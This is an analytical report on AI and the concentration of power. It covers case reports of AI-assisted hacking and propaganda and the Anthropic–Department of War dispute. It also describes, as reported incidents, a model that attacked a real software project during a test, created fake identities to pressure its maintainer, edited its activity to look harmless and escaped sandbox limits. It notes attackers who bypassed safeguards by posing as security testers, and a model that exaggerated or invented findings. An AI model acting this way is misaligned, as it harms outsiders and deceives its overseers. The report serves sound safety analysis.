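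An average over consumer chats would reveal little about powerful people even if some were among the users. If ten of the 1.5 million conversations came from ministers, and all ten had severe potential to distort beliefs, the number of conversations with such potential would rise from about 1,140 to 1,150. Nobody would notice that change, although those ten conversations could affect millions of people.

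Ministers also differ from the people who appear most often in the worrying cases, many of whom were lonely or in crisis and lacked the critics who surround most ministers. While looking for users who deferred to the AI, the researchers also found some who did the reverse and made it call them "Master". They suggest that this could inflate a user's sense of authority, a risk that a measure of deference is poorly designed to detect.

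The data probably exclude a corrupt minister's conversations, because the first model removed those in which users showed malicious intent. The researchers didn't think an AI should empower such users. This makes sense in a study of people losing control to AI, but the rates therefore don't cover people using AI to take control from others.

Johnston and colleagues matched Codex use to job titles at some firms and found that Codex's share of AI output had risen at every level of seniority. Managers and executives used it relatively more for reports and other documents. In Anthropic's June survey, managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 per cent of Claude sessions. Managers may mostly use AI for other work, but these categories can't show who made the decision that a document records.

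The staff of AI companies are the best-documented group of advantaged users, and they delegate far more work to AI than other users do. In one week of June 2026, 28.6 per cent of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents working at once, while about two-thirds of users at other organisations never had more than one. These figures show how much work staff can direct, but not whether OpenAI's leaders still make the company's important decisions.

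Researchers could fill part of this gap with existing methods. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave the models, and Johnston and colleagues showed that a company can link AI use to seniority without anyone reading the messages. Combining the two would show whether senior managers hand over their judgement more or less often than their staff. The same study would be much harder to do on a cabinet of 20 people, because even an average could expose an individual minister. If the government ran the AI on its own computers, the ministers under study might also control the only records.

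## Case reports of individuals and small teams working with AI

Statistics on ordinary use leave out most of the people who use AI against others, but companies and public bodies have described some of them in case reports. These reports can show who set the aim, what the AI did and how the case ended. Unlike randomised trials, they can't measure how much the AI contributed, but they can show what is possible. One of the most striking recent cases of a single person working with AI was legitimate.

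### One researcher and a signature scheme

HAWK was a candidate US government standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a website or message is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's researchers looked for a flaw in HAWK with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. After about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs, they had an attack that halved the effective key size.

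The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical structures HAWK relies on. They mostly advised the AI on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking results. Several copies of the model read the literature, did the mathematics and ran experiments. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a particular kind of symmetry in a lattice would permit an attack, but nobody knew whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. One copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

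For HAWK's smallest key size, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but restoring the intended security would mean doubling the key size, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June and published it on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers helped to verify it, and Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, adds that they then withdrew the scheme. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so no data was at risk.

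A second result from the same project shows that people may struggle to check results as fast as a model produces them. Another researcher asked the model to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first the model wouldn't try, because it considered the task impossible. After setting up the software, the researcher mainly contributed a few short messages insisting on something worth publishing. The model found an improved attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. They couldn't test it by running it, as they could with the HAWK attack, because it was far too slow.

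With AI, one person's output can grow much faster than their ability to check it, even in mathematics, where there is a right answer to check against.

### Extortion and espionage

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort money from them. The campaign hit at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Tenable (2025) reports that Anthropic shut the accounts after these attacks had taken place, then built a screening tool to catch similar activity sooner.

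Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that a single person could now do what might once have needed a skilled team. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, he described Claude as "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, however, Anthropic wrote that people had still been closely involved in directing this kind of operation. Both descriptions can be true if the criminal kept deciding what to do and Claude carried out those decisions.

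The later report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), gives a fuller account of how people and AI divided the work. A Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. The operators chose the targets. Claude then scouted networks, found weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data, stopping for approval before the main escalations. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

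In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, one person could in principle supervise about 20 such jobs at once. Real operators would manage fewer, partly because the group had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work.

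The operators also had to get past the model's training, so they said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was so persistent, and banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

### Stronger cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that the Chinese campaign's methods had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, helped by free software that reproduces much of the same tooling.

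The strongest case for the power of a lone individual is that of a French-speaking political activist who attacked European parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist tracked 42 targets, got inside at least 14, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform. They then combined stolen material with earlier leaks in a search engine containing tens of millions of rows, and published it on the dark web so anyone could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name. The activist chose the targets, while Claude helped write the tools and managed other AI agents that scouted the targets and reviewed code.

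Building a searchable file on a political movement used to take a police state or a large private firm. The activist had no authority to arrest or dismiss anyone in it, but could expose them to people who wished them harm. This is far from a power grab, but it lets one person intimidate others in a way that once required staff, some of whom might have objected or told outsiders.

Another group, in Changsha, China, included two undergraduates. It targeted roughly 50 organisations and used AI agents to search security products for unknown flaws. One of its systems found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and thirteen agents collected documents on a schedule while their owners were away. The collected material matched the interests of Chinese state intelligence, but Anthropic doesn't say that the state commissioned it. If someone did commission it, the students' role was closer to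 that of contractors; otherwise, they were choosing aims that an intelligence service would normally choose.

Established intelligence services also gain from AI. A Russian espionage operation, whose methods Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. The operators stepped in mostly to refine the agents' instructions. AI may therefore have narrowed the gap in technique between students and spies, but the spies still had more to gain from what they stole because a state was ready to use it.

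Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, often gave the AI only a general goal, such as using a stolen password or retrieving data. Anthropic thinks many of them didn't understand the systems they had entered. Unlike the volunteers who set vague goals in the die-roll experiments, these criminals had no obvious need to ease their conscience. Broad goals saved them work and made up for their missing expertise. This suggests that dishonest people will delegate this way even without a guilty conscience.

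Anthropic also reports that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so a scale that grades an AI system only by how independently it acts would miss them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) similarly questions whether an attacker's technical sophistication shows how dangerous they are.

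None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, so they are a poor guide to what the same people could do with better ones. But the claim that such campaigns would once have needed whole teams is Anthropic's judgement, and nobody ran the activist's campaign without AI to see how far it would get.

### Propaganda with and without an audience

The influence campaigns in the same collection suggest that AI makes propaganda much easier to produce but doesn't supply an audience. One person in Gaibandha District in Bangladesh wrote a program that requested fabricated news from Claude in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. The program generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. The material favoured the Awami League, an opposition party, and was meant for rural supporters with limited literacy. The operator used 29 accounts to avoid limits and detection. Matching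 videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience and no sign that the party was involved.

A French advertising agency had more resources but not much more success. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and changed its political positions to suit what Anthropic believes were paying clients. Most of the articles investigators identified attracted little visible interest.

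The results were different for people who already had a way to reach the public. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking coordinator supplied topics and pro-Russian talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, which a local radio station broadcast every day. The coordinator also had Claude draft contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score the staff's articles, and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the coordinator gave the weighting a neutral name and carried on.

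The argument about a ruler's helpers mostly concerns AI that does the helpers' work. At the radio station, AI also helped a manager keep the people who would cooperate and remove those who might not. A government could use AI to do the same to its civil service long before AI could replace civil servants.

Anthropic also traced three accounts to Iranian state propaganda institutions. The users had Claude write campaign plans, invent personas and disguise official messages as independent opinion. AI was only one of several tools, and one institution also had dozens of activists repackage material and paid to promote it on more than 100 channels. Four other accounts supplied material to Russian state media, and text from one of them was broadcast. A Telegram post that exactly matched Claude's text for another of the four had only about 2,000 views.

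Anthropic can see how a campaign is produced better than how it is received, so these figures are uncertain. It also shut several campaigns down before they could find an audience, so their small reach doesn't prove they would have failed. Still, the widest genuine reach came through state radio and television, as expected from Anthropic's comparison if access to an audience matters more than the ability to write. If so, AI may help people who already control institutions more than it helps newcomers.

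Claude's refusals limited some of these operations but did not end them. The coordinator wanted Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, to provoke action against them. Claude refused, and the coordinator attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. In a separate campaign to manipulate Malaysian voters, Claude identified one document as political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording.

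### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, an AI model attacked a real software project although no person had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had given several models a hacking puzzle that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. To see the most the models could do, the testers left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

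UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 looked outside its simulation for a solution to a puzzle. It submitted malicious code to a public project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged it, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same puzzle, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and the investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

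UK AISI ran the puzzle 122 times and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The testers contributed to the problem by not telling the agents not to deceive outsiders and, in some runs, by using a faulty prompt that made the puzzle look impossible to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had the information it needed.

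The model had described the real people as part of the exercise, so it may have attacked because it was mistaken about them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. To the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, they added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample, even after 16 such additions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

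Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they had said attacking would do harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have behaved better partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested. The other models may have attacked more readily if they suspected a simulation and thought nobody could be hurt. The replays are strong evidence that asking a model about its limits is a poor way to predict whether it will keep to them, but weaker evidence about how often it would attack in ordinary use.

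The operators of the Chinese espionage campaign persuaded Claude that a real attack was a security test, and Mythos 5 reached the same false conclusion without anyone trying to deceive it. If a model will attack anything it believes is part of a test, attackers can exploit it by lying about their purpose, and it can also harm people through its own mistake. Better training on this behavior should help with both dangers.

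UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) counts respect for the limits a model has been given as part of alignment. By that standard, the model used illegitimate means to pursue the tester's legitimate aim. In most of the misuse cases, by contrast, the users' aims were illegitimate and the AI did roughly what they wanted.

| Case | Who chose the aim | What people did | What the AI did | Who noticed | What stopped it |
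|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, 2026 | An Anthropic researcher | Managed the project and disclosed the result | Found and tested the attack | The team published it | The work was finished |
| Extortion, 2025 | A criminal | Directed the campaign | Carried out intrusions | Anthropic | Account closures, after at least 17 victims |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | A state-sponsored group | Chose targets and approved key steps | 80–90% of tactical work | Anthropic | Account bans |
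| Political hacking, 2026 | One activist | Chose targets and stole access to AI | Scouted targets and helped build tools | Anthropic | Action by Anthropic |
| Changsha group, 2026 | The group or an unknown sponsor | Built and directed the systems | Searched for flaws and collected documents | Anthropic | Account bans |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | A group with apparent state links | Directed operations and refined instructions | Rebuilt tools and ran parts of intrusions | Anthropic | Action by Anthropic |
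| Bangladeshi fake news, 2026 | One party supporter | Wrote the program | Wrote the stories | Anthropic | Account bans |
| Central African radio, 2026 | A Russian state-directed operation | Supplied talking points and broadcast the result | Wrote scripts and scored staff | Outside investigators | Account removal |
| Iranian propaganda, 2026 | State institutions | Directed and distributed campaigns | Wrote plans, personas and posts | Anthropic | Account bans |
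| UK AISI test, 2026 | Testers set the puzzle; the model chose the victims | Left internet access on and safeguards off | Attacked a software project | UK AISI's security staff and the project's maintainer | Shutdown, and the maintainer's refusal |

UK AISI stopped its runs about an hour after an alert came in, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It controlled the machines and wanted the attack to end, whereas in the misuse cases the people in control wanted the work to continue, so someone else had to intervene. Bans were also easier to evade than a shutdown. The activist worked for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made the activity look like the customers' own, and the Bangladeshi operator moved between accounts.

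### Which cases come to light

Anthropic reported every misuse case in the table, all involving its own model. It describes its 2026 selection as the most notable and novel activity it found, and warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse". They can't show how common such campaigns are or whether AI was decisive in most of them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models as capable and its investigators as effective, though its admission that a criminal used its product against 17 organisations is unflattering.

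Outside sources support some of the evidence. Investigators from the project All Eyes on Wagner, whose tip led Anthropic to the radio operation, independently confirmed who was involved. Microsoft separately described a method the Russian spies used. But most readers cannot check Anthropic's estimate of how much work the AI did, because only the company has the conversations.

Careless groups are probably more likely to be caught. One of the extortionists exposed the address of their own server, and the Iranian users repeatedly named their institutions while talking to Claude. In a hypothetical population of 100 careless groups and 100 careful ones, if the company caught half of the careless groups and 5 per cent of the careful ones, about 91 per cent of the groups it caught would be careless. Someone who read only the published cases would then underestimate how well such groups can hide.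 People who run a downloaded model on their own computers have no account for the developer to ban, and may not appear in the published cases at all.

Investigators could estimate how many cases a company misses by comparing the ones it found with ones that outsiders found independently. If outsiders discovered ten operations that used Claude and Anthropic already knew about four of them, Anthropic might be catching about 40 per cent of such operations. This estimate would be too high if Anthropic and outsiders both tended to find the same clumsy operations.

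Accidents during testing are easier to count, because the testers keep the records and know how many runs there were. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had internet access after being told it was in a simulation without it. The company then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. However, this search covered only the company's own records. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testing organisations announced further cases on a single day in August, including some in which models compromised outside systems.

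The published misuse cases contain no clear example of an AI model steering an honest user or secretly serving its maker. The nearest is a group that sold what it called cheap access to Claude. Customers actually got a different model, along with software that stole their passwords, so they were relying on a tool designed to benefit someone else at their expense. The deception was in the service around the model, so it was much easier to find than a secret loyalty trained into the model itself. A company that looks for malicious customers would probably not notice a well-meaning minister being misled by an AI adviser, and it has little reason to publish evidence that its own leaders had arranged such deception.

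The state-backed operators were discovered because they used a foreign company's service, and the company could examine what they typed and cut them off. No outside company would be monitoring a head of state who ran an obedient model on government computers. That these reports include no coup is therefore only slight evidence that nobody in office is using AI to prepare one.

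## Records of who has the strongest systems and what they gain

AI companies have published a good deal about who gets their strongest systems first and on what terms, and a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government has made emails and contract terms public. A government that runs a model on its own computers can still keep its use secret. Users can have an advantage over others because they get a system earlier, have more computing power, face fewer restrictions or have more control over a model's behaviour. These advantages often go together, but they don't all end in the same way.

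### Four advantages

AI developers always have earlier access to a model than anyone else, because they build and test it before releasing it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, its staff had spent a few weeks using the model to search for flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found thousands of flaws the software's maintainers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. For a time, Anthropic knew ways into much of the world's software that were unknown to almost everyone else. It chose to help the maintainers fix the flaws, but someone preparing to seize power could have kept them secret for later use.

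Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It added about 150 more on 2 June, and a week later released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. If someone asks Fable 5 for help with certain cybersecurity or biology tasks, a different model answers. The public therefore got a model of this class nine weeks later than the first organisations, with restrictions that chosen users didn't face.

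OpenAI has a similar system. The company vets security researchers and gives those it approves a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Government users can also get looser terms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy for the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, had the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts.

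What people gain from the same model depends partly on how much computing power they can use. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost about $100,000 in usage, more than most individuals could spend on a project that might fail. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to organisations using Mythos Preview, enough for 1,000 projects at that cost. A developer also decides how to divide its computing capacity between customers and its own staff.

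Whoever trains a model has most of the power over how it behaves. The court found that Anthropic had no hidden access to Claude once it was running in the department's systems, and couldn't directly see how the department used it. This finding offers little reassurance about secret loyalties, because dispositions trained into a model remain after delivery. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same doubt applies to its other suppliers.

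| Advantage | Who had it in 2026 | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier access | Developers, then chosen partners | Wider release, or rivals catching up |
| More computing power | Developers and rich customers | Cheaper computing, or public funding |
| Fewer restrictions | Developers, vetted security teams and national security agencies | Equally strong models without restrictions |
| Power over behaviour | Developers, and customers able to demand changes | Outside testing, or a choice of unrelated models |

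### What advantaged users stand to gain

A developer that keeps a model to itself gives up sales. Suppose it could earn $1 billion a month by selling a model that rivals will match in six months. Withholding the model would cost it $6 billion. Since it can use the model internally either way, withholding makes financial sense only if keeping the model from everyone else is worth more than $6 billion. For most models it probably isn't. But if a model greatly speeds up AI research, rivals could buy access and use it to catch up, so developers may have the least commercial reason to release the models that would most extend their lead.

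So far, Anthropic has tried to widen access faster than the US government wanted. In spring 2026 it planned to add about 70 organisations to the Mythos Preview programme, and the White House objected. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already had the model, and a source told the Wall Street Journal that more users could hamper the government's own use, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. Officials also cited security, which is a legitimate reason to limit access to a tool for breaking into computers. Anthropic replied that computing power "is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). By June it had added about twice as many organisations as it first proposed.

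Hiding a capability could let a company surprise its rivals or avoid regulation. Anthropic instead publicised what Mythos Preview could do, but it had a commercial reason to, since impressive abilities attract customers and investors. This is weak evidence about other cases, because successful concealment leaves no public record. Companies may also become less open if disclosure costs them money. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the government learned in June that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It then issued an order that took the model off the market for more than two weeks. A developer that expects such an order has a reason to keep similar findings quiet.

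Advantaged users also gain from looser limits, because a model that refuses less is more useful to them. Both customers and developers have acted on this incentive. Security companies spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and the Department of War demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction on its use of Claude.

Developers use AI in their own research, but it is less clear how much this extends their lead. Anthropic's agents now work several times as many hours as its staff, but its research may not have sped up as much, because an hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, and people still have to check the results. Rivals also use agents this way, so a company extends its lead only if its agents are better, more numerous or better used than its rivals'. It has an obvious reason to give its own researchers the best model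 first.

### The dispute over military use of Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Department of War worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department told the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate.

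On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on the government or sabotage its systems. Alternatively, it might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

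Anthropic refused. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The department designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and she blocked both the government-wide ban and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)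 reports, so the department can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

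The majority in Washington worried that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The facts in Lin's order weaken this argument, because Anthropic's limits on military use were only contract terms, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. A model can still refuse a request because of its training, as the disease agency found, but that makes the concern more relevant to trained behaviour than to the contract terms the two sides were negotiating.

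The department also had an argument about who should decide. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a company able to veto military decisions might do so for its own benefit. But if the law is the only limit, the executive branch decides what the law permits until a court or Congress intervenes. That delay makes the coup possible in Davidson's story about a president with a loyal army.

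Anthropic's restrictions would have been a weak safeguard against such a president, because the department could still get AI elsewhere. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns. Anthropic's refusal cost the department time and money, but MeriTalk reported that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from the company's technology.

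Refusing had mixed results for Anthropic too. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But in an April order excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court cited evidence that Anthropic gained from its stand. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had told staff that the public saw them as heroes and that their app was second in the App Store. If customers reward a company for keeping its limits, competition doesn't always push companies to loosen them.

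The government was divided over the designation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in April, while the Pentagon was defending it in court, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around it and use Mythos.

### Rivals, governments and staff

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models as strong as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Such competition makes a long monopoly unlikely, but even a short one can be valuable, since Anthropic needed only weeks to find thousands of flaws. Competition also makes it easier for buyers to replace a supplier that refuses, as the department did. It therefore limits the power of AI companies more than that of the governments that buy from them.

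Open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter, further weaken developers' advantages. Chinese companies' open-weight models remain some months behind the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Wheatley (2026) writes in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that they have caught up. Within months, then, other people get much of the same capability, and no company can withdraw it or keep restrictions on it in place. This also helps criminals and governments with harmful aims, and people with more computing power can still run more copies.

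The state can move much faster than a competitor. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply, and that the order gave no details of the security concern. According to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to take further steps against misuse. Access began to return on 1 July.

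This makes it harder to believe that an American AI company could openly defy its government. It also shows how much control the executive branch can gain over the strongest models without owning the companies. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts. That would also make it harder for a president to use the power to reward loyal companies.

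Staff can object from inside a company or leave it. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he thought the two companies were acting irresponsibly and were more concerned with beating each other. According to Axios, he gave up his equity to leave. He also called on other staff to reconsider their work. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone.

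By mid-August, OpenAI had also lost several senior people responsible for safety or ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). They included Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics. The Next Web reports that the company had already disbanded one safety team in May 2024 and another in February 2026. Internal safety teams are a weak check on a company's leaders because those leaders can reorganise them.

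Coxon's resignation shows that some employees will give up a lot of money over a company's conduct. It isn't evidence that anyone at Anthropic was planning to take power, because his warning was mainly about AI escaping human control. But when objectors leave, they may make the company easier to misuse. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees would expose a plot, and that a project needs 20 people chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 20 would expose it is about 88 per cent. If half of the 100 have already resigned over other matters, the chance falls to about 66 per cent. Plotters would choose their helpers more carefully than at random, and could use AI agents so that they need fewer.

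Former employees can speak more freely, which may make up for some of this loss. Staff can also act together across companies. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Department of War, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI, however, had just made its own deal with the department.

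### Two readings of restricted release

Anthropic presents restricted release as a way to give defenders a head start. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. In June, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. By then, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Fixing a flaw protects everyone who uses the software, including people who will never have access to the model. Secrecy alone would not have produced that benefit, and releasing the model publicly right away would have given attackers the same tool before defenders could fix the flaws.

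The head start has limits. Anthropic says checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so the number of known but unrepaired flaws can keep growing. People can also gain access without permission, and in April the company was investigating possible unauthorised use of Mythos Preview.

On the other reading, restricted release lets a few companies decide who can defend themselves and who can compete. Axios describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because security companies need their approval to use the best models. Many of the first partners were already among the world's largest technology companies. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By June it had admitted roughly 200 organisations, at most about 0.1 per cent of that number.

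Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related argument in August, warning that people frightened of losing control of AI might trade away liberty for safety and leave the technology in the hands of a few. Wheatley takes this as a criticism of Amodei. Altman is not wrong merely because he has a commercial interest in the argument and his own company restricts access to some of its models.

Both readings fit the Mythos release, which gave defenders time to repair software and also let Anthropic decide who could take part. Misuse is the stronger concern while dangerous flaws remain unfixed and few attackers have comparable tools. As rivals catch up, keeping the tools from legitimate defenders prevents fewer attacks and increasingly serves to protect the people who already have the tools.

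Anthropic has widened access since April, which counts against the idea that it simply wanted to keep the model for itself and its partners. In October it opened its programme for security professionals to more applicants, with three levels of access, but it still decides who qualifies. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to host large cybersecurity projects like this one. If that body also chose who got access, Anthropic would have less power to favour its partners or punish its critics.

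## Safeguards built for autonomous AI, applied to AI-assisted people

A person authorized to use a strong model can still misuse it, but in 2026 AI companies rebuilt many of their safeguards to address the danger of models acting on their own. In July, OpenAI research models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company then tightened its requirements for training, testing and release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Most of these requirements restrain the model, and it is less clear what they do to stop a person from misusing it.

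Suppose a senior employee of an AI company wants to take it over. She asks an internal model, which she is authorised to use, to write a paper persuading the board to dismiss the chief executive and appoint her. She also asks it to search staff messages for secrets she could use to blackmail two directors, and to change the company's permissions so that only she can approve changes to the next model's training. The board paper is ordinary office politics, and the blackmail is a crime. The permissions change may look like routine administration, but it would let her make the next model secretly loyal to her.

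### Rules for how models behave

Anthropic's constitution sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The version published in January 2026 asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab has always needed, and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. The prohibition is absolute only for attempts to seize extreme control over society, the military or the economy. In smaller cases, Claude has to judge whether the person is using a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. By that standard, it should help with the board paper and refuse the blackmail. Its answer on the permissions change would depend on whether it realised what the change was for.

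OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules than on character, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The October 2026 version accounts for people with bad aims, since it lists three sources of risk: manipulation by third parties, failures by the model itself, and harmful instructions from users or developers. It also forbids agents from using delegation to get around a restriction. For example, an agent that is not allowed to search for blackmail material should not ask another agent to do it.

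The Spec offers less protection if the person with the harmful aim oversees the model. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while developers and users direct a model within those boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and flag signs that someone has compromised its oversight. If that person runs the team that corrects the model, she has the authority the model is supposed to accept, and its warning might go to her own team.

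OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover, together with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. In this example, the employee's intent conflicts with the company's, and the model has to decide whose to follow. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is a struggle for control of a company in which both sides hold real authority.

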